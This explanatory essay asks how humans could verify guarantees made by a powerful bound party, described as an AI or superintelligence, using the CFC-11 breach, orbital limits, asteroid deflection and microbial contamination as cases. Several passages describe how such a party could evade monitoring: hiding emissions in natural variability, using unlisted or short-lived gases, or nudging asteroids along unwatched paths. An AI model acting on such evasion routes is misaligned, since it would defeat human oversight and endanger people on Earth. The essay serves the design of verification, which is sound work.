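Humans have already used their own instruments to detect a breach of the Montreal Protocol, without help from whoever was responsible. Every country has joined this 1987 agreement, which phases out gases that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air where ozone blocks most of the Sun's UV-B. One of these gases is CFC-11, which factories used mainly to make insulating foam. It still supplies about a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Governments agreed to end CFC production by 2010, and they reported almost no CFC-11 production from 2006 onward.

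### A gas that declined too slowly

Old foam and refrigeration equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, a stock chemists call the bank. The bank leaks slowly, while sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a little under 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. As the bank shrank, the leaks should have shrunk too, and the atmospheric concentration should have fallen faster.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

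The change could have come from higher emissions or from a shift in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it. Two other observations pointed to higher emissions. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by half, which simulations with constant emissions never reproduced. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring air from eastern Asia, samples with high levels of other industrial gases also had high levels of CFC-11, but only after 2012.

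Emissions estimated with a simple model were 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000. Simulations with observed winds suggested that the true rise might be as little as half that. Later work corrected for the winds and again found a rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year, for 2014–2018.

Faster leaks from the bank could have explained the emissions without any wrongdoing only if the leak rate had doubled in 15 years. American emissions were also falling, although the United States has some of the oldest foam. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11 and not reporting it. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland, called it "rogue production" in an interview with the Associated Press (2018).

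Emissions had started rising in 2013. Scientists were discussing the odd trend at conferences by 2016, but the paper did not come out until May 2018.

### How small a leak can humans see?

The atmosphere weighs about 5.15 × 10¹⁸ kg, and a mole of air weighs about 0.029 kg, so there are about 1.78 × 10²⁰ moles of air. One part per trillion of that is 1.78 × 10⁸ moles. A mole of CFC-11 weighs 0.137 kg, so raising the global average by 1 ppt takes

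1.78 × 10⁸ × 0.137 ≈ 2.44 × 10⁷ kg, or about 24,400 tonnes

This figure can be checked against the measured trend. If C is the concentration in ppt, E the yearly emissions in tonnes and τ the average time a molecule lasts, the yearly change in C is

E / 24,400 − C / τ

The concentration of CFC-11 averaged about 247 ppt from 2002 to 2012, and Montzka and colleagues used an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years. At those values, sunlight removes 4.3 ppt a year. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year add 2.2 ppt, so the concentration falls by 2.1 ppt a year, which matches the stations' measurements. With emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year and a concentration of 232 ppt, the calculated fall is 1.3 ppt a year, close to the measured average of about 1.2 for 2014–2018.

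The error in the yearly global average is 0.1 to 0.2 ppt, or 2,400 to 4,900 tonnes by this arithmetic. Montzka and colleagues give a somewhat smaller range, 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes. A leak of a few thousand tonnes in a single year is therefore near the network's detection limit. A smaller leak can be detected if it persists, since 1,000 tonnes a year adds about 0.2 ppt in five years.

Uncertainty about leaks from the bank, the CFC-11 still held in products such as old foam, makes cheating harder to detect than instrument error does. If the bank leaked 4.1% a year instead of 3.2%, it would release about 13,000 more tonnes a year. Cheating limited to 3,000 tonnes a year would probably have gone undetected, because people would have attributed the extra CFC-11 to old foam.

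### From a reading to a province

Global averages cannot show where a gas comes from, so scientists looked for the source using two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. The concentration at these stations is at a baseline when the wind brings clean ocean air and jumps when the wind blows from a source.

European governments use a table of weather-model results to calculate where known sulphur emissions will fall. To find an unknown source, scientists run the same kind of calculation in reverse:

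1. For each reading, a computer releases thousands of imaginary particles at the station and follows them backwards through the recorded winds.
2. It counts how long the particles spent near the ground in each region. This gives h, the amount by which one unit of emissions from that region would have raised the reading.
3. It looks for the set of regional emissions that best fits all the readings together.

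In symbols, a reading y at time t is

y_t = b + Σ h_ti x_i

where b is the baseline and x_i is the unknown emission from region i. Take an invented case with two regions. On Monday, each thousand tonnes a year from region A would raise the reading by 0.5 ppt and each thousand from region B by 0.1, and the station measures 5.5 ppt above baseline. On Thursday the wind has turned, the sensitivities are 0.1 and 0.4, and the station measures 3.0. Only one answer fits both days: A emits 10,000 tonnes a year and B emits 5,000. Real winds are uncertain and there are many regions, so scientists need years of readings and report a range.

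Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in a 2019 study. Some of them explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from the region were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This increase made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because the stations are insensitive to western China and much of the world has no station nearby. The study's account in The Conversation (2019) acknowledges such gaps in the networks.

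The method also could not identify an industry, let alone a factory, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes. That evidence came from investigations on the ground. The campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had both reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. But the inspectors found far too little production to explain the emissions, so inspections alone would have made the breach look minor.

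Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes. Eastern China's emissions fell below their level before the breach. If emissions stay this low, the delay to the ozone layer's recovery should be small. But most of the illegal gas is probably still inside foam. Estimates of how much it added to the bank range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. The range is wide because the stations can detect only gas that has already leaked.

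### Why this was an easy case

CFC-11 has almost no natural source, and legal production was near zero, so nobody could attribute the excess to either. Laboratories were already measuring the gas because the treaty lists it, and it stays in the air for about half a century. Two independent networks track it, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other by laboratories in several countries, so no single government could have suppressed the finding. A party bound by a guarantee to humans might release gases for which most of these conditions don't hold.

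If the bound party released a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the effect on the global average concentration would be very hard to detect, even though the release would be some 77,000 times the mass of the extra CFC-11. It takes about 7.8 billion tonnes to raise the average by one part per million, so the release would add only 0.13 parts per million to the yearly rise. That rise can change by one part per million from one year to the next as forests and oceans respond to the weather. Measuring carbon-14 helps a little, because fossil carbon contains none and scientists can therefore distinguish it from carbon that forests release. However, they cannot distinguish the bound party's coal from anyone else's.

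Methane has similar problems. Wetlands and other natural sources emit much of it, and scientists still disagree about why its concentration has risen since 2007. Possible causes include wetlands, farming, fossil fuels and slower breakdown in the air, and an accused party could blame any of them. Satellites can photograph a big plume from a single site, so this excuse works best for a party that spreads its releases out.

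An unlisted compound may escape notice because nobody looks for it. One of NOAA's instruments identifies CFC-11 mainly by a molecular fragment of mass 103, and such an instrument does not report compounds it isn't set up to detect. In 2014 Johannes Laube and colleagues reported four previously unnoticed ozone-destroying gases, with combined emissions of more than 74,000 tonnes. They could reconstruct the gases' history because Australian scientists had been storing tanks of clean air from Tasmania since 1978 and old snow in Greenland also traps air.

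A guarantee should probably include its own tanks of sealed air, kept in several countries. A default limit on every unlisted substance, like the default for radiation, is easy to write but has no effect unless someone can test for the substance later. With the stored air, chemists could look for a compound decades after its release, provided it did not react with the container.

Stored air is less useful for studying short-lived gases, because the sample has to be taken at the right time and place. The fraction of a gas left after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the gas's average lifetime in years. After five years, 92% of a release of CFC-11 remains. Dichloromethane, a solvent that harms ozone but that the Protocol does not control, has a lifetime of about half a year, so only 0.005% remains after five years. If a gas killed insects and broke down within a week, air sampled after that week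 would contain no trace of it.

A bound party in space might be easier to catch than a foam maker in one respect. CFC-11 enters the air at the ground and breaks down high up, so it is scarcer in the stratosphere. A long-lived gas released from orbit would at first be more plentiful in the stratosphere and would take a couple of years to mix down to the stations. Balloons could detect this reversed pattern before the gas reached the stations, and no human factory could produce the pattern, although rockets might.

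### Limits on production, emissions or concentration

The Montreal Protocol limits production and consumption and leaves emissions mostly alone. Drafters of a guarantee could choose any of the three quantities below.

| Limit on | How humans would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Visit factories; track raw materials and trade | Requires access to the factories |
| Emissions | Calculate them from concentrations and winds | Works only near stations, and only if other sources are small or well known |
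| Concentration | Measure the air | Combines everyone's emissions and responds late |

A production limit applies earliest, before the gas is in foam or in the air. But humans probably couldn't inspect a chemical plant in the asteroid belt, and a superintelligent host could presumably show them whatever it liked. Concentration is the only one of the three that humans can check entirely by themselves.

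A fixed ceiling on concentration would have missed the CFC-11 breach because the concentration never stopped falling. Scientists noticed the breach only because the concentration was falling more slowly than they expected. For a gas that is already declining, the limit has to decline too, and both sides have to agree beforehand on how much of the gas is still held in existing products and how long it lasts in the atmosphere.

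Humans would also need to keep policing themselves. Human foam makers broke the Montreal Protocol, and investigators would have to rule out another such group before accusing an AI of releasing CFC-11. Production reports and factory inspections would still be worth having on Earth, even if they were useless for checking the bound party.

A limit on the harm itself, here the loss of ozone, would be unreliable because ozone varies too much with the weather. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025 and the largest in a decade in 2026. NOAA (2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track, so a limit on the size of the hole would have produced a false accusation this year.

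### Leaks that the treaty allows

Exemptions can do as much damage as cheating. The Protocol doesn't restrict ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, known as feedstocks, although countries have to report them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators granted the exemption on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. It projects 3.6% for the rest of the century if nothing changes. *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar and tropical regions by 6 to 11 years. That is much more than the illegal CFC-11 is likely to delay it, and it would happen without any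 breach of the Protocol. An exemption in a guarantee should probably expire unless measurements keep confirming the leak rate that justified it.

Measurements of other gases don't match official records either. Luke Western and colleagues found in 2023 that emissions of five less common CFCs had risen between 2010 and 2020. Three of them can escape while factories make replacement chemicals, but the other two have no known use that would explain the rise. The air also contains more HFC-23 than countries' reports can account for. This powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making a refrigerant. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily.

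Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists space debris alongside feedstocks as a threat to the ozone layer. Old satellites burn up on re-entry and leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol does not limit these particles.

### The network in 2026

The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ground network for tracking the ozone layer's recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). This network is partly separate from the one that measures CFCs, but a guarantee would need both, because ozone measurements show whether the layer is recovering and CFC measurements help show why.

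Governments have known since 2019 that large regions have no station able to locate a source. In Kigali they discussed building some, particularly in the Global South. They agreed that the issue was important, but not on operating arrangements for the host countries. The discussion, which also covered liability, ended without a decision.

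## Moving planets, moons and asteroids: limits on orbital disturbance

Gases, light and heat must reach Earth to harm it, so humans can measure them as they arrive, but gravity already reaches everywhere. A metal box screens out an electric field because positive and negative charges in the metal shift until they cancel it. Mass has only one sign, so no material can shield Earth from an object's gravity.

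People on the ground would notice the tides that a heavy object raises, but not its pull on the whole planet. The Sun pulls Earth about 180 times as hard as the Moon does but raises tides less than half as high, because the tidal effect shrinks with the cube of distance and the pull only with the square.

A limit on tides would therefore miss a lot. Suppose the bound party moved a body as heavy as Jupiter past Earth at a distance d of 11.4 million kilometres, about thirty times as far away as the Moon. Its tide would be no higher than the Moon's. But if it passed at a speed v of 30 km/s, it would change Earth's velocity by up to

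2GM / (dv) ≈ 740 m/s

Earth orbits the Sun at 29.8 km/s. A push that sped it up enough to make its orbit about 5% larger would reduce the sunlight it receives by almost a tenth. A guarantee needs a limit on tides to protect coasts, and separate limits on changes to Earth's orbit, tilt and spin.

### How far Earth could move

If the Sun's output is L, the sunlight at distance d is S = L / (4πd²). For a small change in distance,

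ΔS / S ≈ −2 Δd / d

Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight if it moved 0.5% farther from the Sun, which is about 750,000 km, or nearly twice the distance to the Moon. Its distance from the Sun already varies by 5 million km between January and July because the orbit is slightly oval, so the limit has to apply to the average distance.

The length of the year provides an easy check on Earth's average distance from the Sun. It is proportional to that distance to the power 1.5, so an increase of 750,000 km would add 2.7 days. In the second century BC, the Greek astronomer Hipparchus measured the year to within about six minutes by comparing solstices more than a century apart. An error of that size corresponds to roughly 1,200 km in Earth's distance from the Sun.

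Modern astronomers time radio signals to spacecraft and planets, then fit all the distances to one model of the solar system. *Testing Theories of Gravity with Planetary Ephemerides* (2023) lists the average accuracy of each kind of measurement:

| Target | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Radio link to orbiters | 1–2 m |
| Mercury | Radio link to an orbiter | 5 m |
| Venus | Radio link to an orbiter | 7 m |
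| Jupiter | Radio link to an orbiter | 20 m |
| Mercury | Radar echo from the surface | 900 m |
| Venus | Radar echo from the surface | 1,400 m |

*Close encounters of the primordial kind* (2023) puts the accuracy for Mars closer to 10 cm. Even an accuracy of 2 m is hundreds of millions of times finer than a 1% limit on sunlight requires.

The radar echoes may be more useful to a guarantee than the radio links, despite being much less precise, because they need no equipment at the far end. An orbiter's radio receives a signal and sends it back, so a bound party that controlled the orbiter could fake a distance by changing the delay. But few dishes can transmit a strong enough signal for radar. *Newsletter November 2026* (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, 2026) lists every antenna that has supplied radar positions for near-Earth asteroids. The most productive, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, stopped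 work in 2020, and the second most productive, a 70-metre dish in California, is under maintenance.

The Moon's distance is the best measured of all. Observatories fire laser pulses at reflectors on its surface and time their return, with one millimetre of distance corresponding to 6.7 trillionths of a second. The Apollo-era reflectors are panels of many small prisms. As the Moon rocks slightly, one side of a panel tips towards Earth and returns its light early, which smears the pulse. NGLR-1, which landed in March 2025, avoids this by using a single large prism. *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP* (Bargiacchi, Chandler and colleagues, 2026) examines its first results. In one session at Wettzell in Germany, 37 returns scattered by 40 trillionths of a second after a slow trend was removed. This scatter is equivalent to about 6 mm per return, so averaging all 37 would reduce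 the random error to about 1 mm.

With measurements this good, natural drift is a bigger problem than error. The Moon recedes by 3.8 cm a year because tides transfer energy from Earth's spin to the Moon's orbit, and the day grows longer by about two thousandths of a second per century. Earth's own orbit widens by a centimetre or two a year as the Sun loses mass. If a guarantee allowed the Moon's distance to change by one metre from its present value, natural drift would exceed that limit in about 26 years. The baseline therefore has to be a predicted path, which both sides calculate in advance and update as they learn more.

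### A million flybys

The most detailed plan for moving Earth, by Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) in *Astronomical engineering*, is meant to protect life from the brightening Sun. In about 1.1 billion years the Sun will be 11% brighter than now, enough to devastate life on the surface. If Earth were moved out to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun, it would still get about as much sunlight as today in 6.3 billion years, when the Sun will be 2.2 times as bright.

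Their method is the gravity assist that spacecraft use to gain speed from a planet, but here the planet gains the energy:

1. An icy body or asteroid of 10¹⁹ kg, roughly 200 km across, falls in from far beyond Neptune.
2. It passes just in front of Earth, about 10,000 km from Earth's centre, and pulls the planet forward. Earth gains energy and the object loses it.
3. On its way out, the object passes Jupiter and regains the energy.
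4. Near the far end of its orbit, engines correct its course. It returns about 6,000 years after its last visit.

Raising Earth's orbit to 1.5 times its present size takes 8.7 × 10³² joules. A passing object can transfer about 10⁸ joules to Earth per kilogram of its mass, so an object of about 10¹⁹ kilograms supplies 10²⁷ joules per pass, and the whole move takes nearly a million passes. Korycansky and colleagues call the general problem "almost alarmingly feasible".

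By the same figures, one pass today would widen Earth's orbit by about 56 km. Sunlight would fall by less than one part in a million, too little for any radiometer to detect, but the year would lengthen by 18 seconds and ranging would detect the shift immediately. About 13,000 such passes would reduce Earth's sunlight by 1%. One object would need 80 million years to make that many passes, but a bound party could send thousands of objects. A cumulative cap on orbital change would stop the project early, whereas a floor on sunlight would allow thousands of passes first.

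The side effects might be worse than the loss of sunlight. Each pass would briefly raise tides around ten times as strong as the Moon's. Repeated passes could change Earth's spin unless inbound and outbound encounters alternated to cancel the effect. Earth would probably lose the Moon, although extra flybys could bring it along. Jupiter would move about 0.5% closer to the Sun, which could destabilise some asteroids. Each arrival at Earth would have to be timed to within 10 to 100 seconds, and a collision would sterilise the planet, at least down to bacteria.

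A guarantee that fixed Earth's orbit forever would forbid humans from moving the planet outward to escape the brightening Sun. But the Sun takes roughly 100 million years to brighten by 1%, so drafters can safely let later humans decide whether to allow such a move.

### Why the other planets matter

Flybys change the size of Earth's orbit, while the other planets mostly change its shape and orientation. Over many thousands of years, the orbit varies from nearly circular to an eccentricity of about 0.06, which raises the total sunlight Earth receives in a year by less than 0.2%. But together with changes in Earth's tilt, these changes can alter midsummer sunlight in the far north by about a fifth, and these variations set the timing of the ice ages.

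| What changes | Period (years) | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the orbit | 405,000 and about 100,000 | Venus and Jupiter, with Mars contributing to the shorter cycle |
| Tilt, between 22.1° and 24.5° | 41,000 | The planets tip the plane of the orbit while the Moon and Sun turn Earth's axis |
| Season when Earth is closest to the Sun | 19,000 to 23,000 | The Moon and Sun turn the axis; Jupiter and Venus turn the orbit |

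Geologists have found the 405,000-year cycle in rocks more than 200 million years old, so life on Earth has had a long time to adapt to it.

Jupiter causes about 60% of the slow turning of Earth's oval orbit, and Venus about 30%. The orbit now takes about 112,000 years to turn once relative to the stars. Subtracting Jupiter's share suggests that one turn would take about 280,000 years without Jupiter, which would change the timing of ice ages. The planets also stabilise each other. Korycansky and colleagues cite simulations in which removing Earth destabilised Venus and Mercury within a relatively short time.

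Dismantling a planet isn't necessarily harmful in this way. Over thousands of years, a planet affects its neighbours roughly as if its mass were spread along its orbit. If a bound party turned Mercury into solar collectors and left them near Mercury's path, their slow effect on Earth would be much the same as Mercury's, which causes only about 1% of the turning anyway. Moving Jupiter's mass out of the solar system would change the slow effect on Earth far more. A guarantee should therefore limit where large masses go, but it need not require every planet to stay in one piece.

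The Moon supplies about two-thirds of the twisting force that turns Earth's axis once every 26,000 years. Without the Moon, the axis would turn about a third as fast, close to the rates at which the planets tip Earth's orbit, and the planets' small effects on Earth's tilt could build up. In 1993, Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated that a moonless Earth's tilt could wander between 0 and about 85 degrees. At tilts above 54 degrees, the poles get more sunlight over a year than the equator. Jack Lissauer and colleagues ran longer simulations in 2012 and found that the tilt typically varied by only 20 to 25 degrees over hundreds of millions of years, which is still about ten times the present range.

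Humans could complain before the climate changed. Jupiter's pull regularly shifts Earth several thousand kilometres from where it would otherwise be, so moving Jupiter would show up in ranging data within a few years at most. Astronomers could then calculate for themselves how the move would affect the climate cycles. The program that Bargiacchi and colleagues used to analyse the lunar data is open-source and dates from the 1960s, so it would be hard for an AI system to have corrupted every copy.

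These calculations are reliable only for a limited time ahead, because the motions of the planets are chaotic. Laskar found that an error of 15 metres in Earth's position today grows to only about 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres after 100 million. Even a mining project in the asteroid belt that is not meant to cause harm will change Earth's position in the very distant future, and nobody could predict whether the change will be for better or worse. A guarantee could sensibly limit the predicted change in Earth's orbit and tilt over the next million years or so, but it cannot cover later changes.

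### An asteroid breaks no orbital limit until it hits

The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago was 10 to 12 km across and contributed to the extinction of nearly 75% of species (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, 2026, *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons*). If it was as dense as ordinary rock and hit at 20 km/s, it changed the average size of Earth's orbit by less than 100 metres. Even if a limit on orbital change were strict enough to prohibit this, the breach would occur only after the asteroid had hit.

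Thoss and Burkert (2024), in *Primordial Black Holes in the Solar System*, simulated large numbers of asteroid-mass black holes passing among the planets and found that they would change the distance between Earth and Mars by less than the measurement error. Tracking Earth's motion would therefore give no useful warning of an approaching asteroid of similar mass.

Limits on energy work no better. A rock 140 metres across could devastate a region with an explosion of about 170 megatons, but that is only as much energy as Earth intercepts from the Sun in four seconds.

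The push needed to aim an asteroid at Earth can be very small if it comes early. Suppose the bound party speeds up an asteroid by 1 cm/s, ten years before it would have passed close by. Multiplying speed by time gives a displacement of about 3,200 km. The true figure is larger because the push also changes the orbit. A fractional increase in speed of δv/v makes a nearly circular orbit larger by 2δv/v and its period longer by 3δv/v, so the asteroid falls behind its old schedule a little more on every lap. After a time t the lag is about

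3 δv t = 3 × 0.01 × (3.16 × 10⁸) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁶ m

or 9,500 km. Earth's radius is 6,371 km, so this can turn a near miss into a hit, or a hit into a miss. The exact result depends on the angle at which the two paths cross.

### What DART did to its target

NASA tested such a push on 26 September 2022, when its 580 kg DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos is about 151 metres across and circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatened Earth. The designers chose a pair because astronomers could use ground-based telescopes to time Dimorphos's orbit, which took about 12 hours.

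The impact shortened that orbit by 33 minutes. According to *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact*, the spacecraft's momentum alone would have shortened it by about 7 minutes. The rest came from debris that flew backwards off the asteroid, pushing it as exhaust pushes a rocket. *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* puts the change in the asteroid's speed at 2.7 mm/s.

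Europe's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that the crater is almost as wide as Dimorphos, which now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders, ranging from the size of a football to that of a washing machine, are moving around the two asteroids.

The push also changed the pair's path around the Sun. In *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) measured a change in speed of 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second, which shortened the pair's 770-day orbit by 0.15 seconds. This was the first detected human effect on a celestial body's orbit around the Sun. The researchers estimate that debris escaping from the pair roughly doubled the spacecraft's push.

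The team found this change by combining radar with 22 sightings of Didymos passing in front of a star, which volunteers around the world recorded between October 2022 and March 2025. A secret push of 1 cm/s would be about 850 times larger. It would also stand out from natural causes, since the uneven heat that asteroids give off usually changes their speed by no more than tens of micrometres per second each year. So humans could detect tampering with any asteroid they had tracked carefully before and after the push.

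### Sagan and Ostro's warning

Technology that can divert an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one towards it. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that this technology is even more dangerous than the asteroids. Sagan compared developing it to the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina draining a marsh to improve public health. In Skeptic's retelling, the marsh had also protected Camarina from its enemies, who destroyed the city once the marsh was gone.

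The warning depends on whether deflection technology is more likely to cause an impact than to prevent one. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives estimates equivalent to one impact by an asteroid over 140 metres every 11,000 to 25,000 years. Deflection technology can prevent at most that many, so it makes people less safe if the chance that somebody uses it to cause such an impact is higher than about 1 in 10,000 per year.

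Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that they aren't a pressing danger. One good reason to agree is that a government with nuclear missiles can destroy a city within an hour, while an asteroid takes years to arrive, and the victims may see it coming and deflect it again. Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a defender can push harder than necessary and still make it miss. With ten years' notice, a 10 cm/s push meant to bring an asteroid onto Earth has to be accurate to within about 7%, and the models underestimated DART's effect.

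A writer in Scientific American argues that spacecraft collisions like DART's could deflect the vast majority of threatening objects without nuclear explosives. A second spacecraft could then hover near an object and use its gravity to make fine corrections to the object's path. This would remove most of the need to keep nuclear devices ready for launch, but an attacker could use the same fine corrections to aim the object.

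These replies are fairly convincing when the bound party is a human government, but much weaker when it is a superintelligence, which could wait decades, correct its aim as often as it liked and stop humans from launching anything in defence. It would not need unusual tools either, since about five collisions like DART's would change the velocity of a 140-metre asteroid by 1 cm/s.

### What the surveys would miss

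Astronomers had catalogued 43,227 near-Earth asteroids by the start of December 2026, according to the ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026*. Hadjara and colleagues estimate that surveys have found about 95% of those over 1 km, 40% of those between 140 metres and 1 km, and 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres. Other recent estimates for all asteroids over 140 metres range from 38% to 55%.

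The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will help find asteroids that are going to hit Earth. In simulations reported in *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026), it found 79.7% of those over 140 metres, but only 39.0% more than a year before impact. For those between 50 and 140 metres, the figures were 50.3% and 10.1%. Ground-based telescopes also can't look close to the Sun, so asteroids coming from that direction are often noticed very late. NASA (2026) is still building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding dark asteroids that visible-light surveys miss.

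All these percentages are for natural asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits much like those of known ones, and the impactors in the Rubin simulation were also based on the natural population. A bound party could put an asteroid on an orbit that natural ones rarely follow, send it in from the Sun's direction, or wait until a survey had listed it as harmless before pushing it.

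A limit on moving asteroids has to apply when the push happens, to the path that the asteroid will follow afterwards. An asteroid travelling at 20 km/s would breach a border ten million kilometres from Earth less than six days before it hit. The guarantee could require the bound party to announce every change it makes to an asteroid's orbit, and forbid any change that brings the predicted path within a set distance of Earth during the next few centuries. Humans could check the announced changes by radar, but they would find an unannounced one only if they were already watching that asteroid.

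## Microbes and other self-copying matter: harm too small for a mass limit

Several thousand tonnes of matter from space fall on Earth every year, nearly all of it dust. A guarantee could therefore set a mass limit for small objects at about this natural level. In 2021, Julien Rojas and colleagues estimated from grains in Antarctic snow that about 5,200 tonnes of dust reach the ground each year. More arrives at the top of the atmosphere, where much of it burns up. *How long-lived grains dominate the shape of the Zodiacal Cloud* (2024) uses a main figure of 19,600 ± 7,500 kg a day, or about 7,200 tonnes a year, from one family of comets alone. Estimates of the total range from 1,800 to 100,000 tonnes a year, according to *On the Anthropogenic and Natural Injection of Matter into Earth's Atmosphere* (2020).

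The uncertainty hardly matters here. A typical bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so a limit of 5,000 tonnes a year would admit

(5 × 10⁶) / 10⁻¹⁵ = 5 × 10²¹ bacteria

or some 600 billion for every person alive. Cutting the limit a billionfold, to five grams, would still admit about 600 per person.

### Why a smaller allowance barely helps

A limit on heat or sulphur assumes that harm grows with quantity, so that half as much does roughly half the damage or less. Bacteria multiply after they arrive. If N₀ cells land and double every τ days, then after t days there are

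N = N₀ × 2^(t/τ)

A single bacterium that divided once a day, with nothing to stop it, would have 5,000 tonnes of descendants after 72 days. If a million bacteria landed instead of one, they would reach that mass only 20 days sooner. In practice, food runs out and other organisms eat the newcomers, but those checks depend on the kind of bacterium and where it lands, and hardly at all on how many arrive.

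The number that arrive does affect the chance of getting started. Suppose each cell divides with probability b and dies first with probability d = 1 − b. Its line ends if it dies, or if it divides and the lines of both daughters end, so the probability q that the line eventually dies out satisfies

q = d + bq²

If b is larger than d, then q = d/b. A cell with a 60% chance of dividing therefore has a one-in-three chance of founding a lasting population. If ten such cells land, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%.

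Most bacteria that land somewhere unsuitable have a much smaller chance, p. If N of them arrive independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ Np, when Np is small

To keep P below one in 10,000 under the 5,000-tonne limit, p would have to be below 2 × 10⁻²⁶, and no experiment could establish that. If the unlikely event happens, the harm is about the same whether one cell arrived or a trillion, so a limit on quantity can reduce only the probability of harm.

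### Spore limits for Mars

Space agencies have worked on this problem since the 1960s, though mostly on the reverse case of keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of those worlds, and adverse changes on Earth from matter that spacecraft bring back. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, publishes voluntary guidelines for doing so, a field called planetary protection. COSPAR says the guidelines are meant to protect the search for life from false alarms, and Earth from returned material, rather than to protect other worlds for their own sake.

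The current edition, COSPAR (2026), gives these limits. Spores are a dormant form of some bacteria that can survive heat and drought.

| Mission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mars lander | 500,000 spores in total, at most 300,000 of them on surfaces, averaging at most 300 per square metre |
| Mars lander that looks for living organisms, or enters a region where Earth microbes might grow | 30 spores on surfaces, or on the parts that matter |
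| Mars orbiter | 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years and 5% in the next 30, or else the lander limits |
| Mission to an icy world | Less than a 1-in-10,000 chance, over 1,000 years, of putting a living Earth organism somewhere warm enough to grow |
| Return of samples that might contain life | Full containment, with no number given |

COSPAR explains that the lander limits evolved from calculations based on a 1-in-10,000 chance of suitable growth conditions on Mars. Scientists chose to count spores during NASA's Viking programme, which landed on Mars in 1976, because spores are among the hardest microbes to kill. Engineers meet a limit of 30 spores by calculation rather than by counting that low. They first show that the surfaces carry no more than 300,000 spores, then apply a treatment that kills at least 9,999 in every 10,000.

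The Mars limits protect the planet for 50 years after each launch, on the assumption that scientists will have done their first search for life by then. A guarantee to humans has no end date and has to cover far more launches. COSPAR's general guideline caps the total contamination risk to a planet at one in 1,000, and ten missions with a risk of one in 10,000 each would reach that cap. Ten thousand such missions would bring the risk to 63%, so a limit for a party with millions of machines has to apply to all of them together.

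### The one-in-ten-thousand limit for icy moons

Several moons of the outer planets have oceans under their ice, and a single microbe that reached one could spread through all of it. Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman proposed a way of calculating such risks in 1965, and COSPAR's list of factors for icy worlds follows the same approach. In simplified form,

P ≈ N₀ × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

N₀ is the number of organisms on the spacecraft at launch. The other terms are the fractions that survive the cruise (s₁), the radiation near the target (s₂), and the landing or crash (s₃), and the fraction that then reaches somewhere warm enough and multiplies there (s₄).

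Suppose, with invented values, that N₀ is a million organisms, s₁ = 0.1, s₂ = 0.001, s₃ = 0.1 and s₄ = 0.0001. P is then one in 1,000, ten times the limit, so the engineers have to reduce N₀ to 100,000. They can measure something close to N₀ in a clean room. But s₄ depends on how ice moves on a moon where nobody has drilled, and if their estimate of it is wrong by a factor of 100, so is P.

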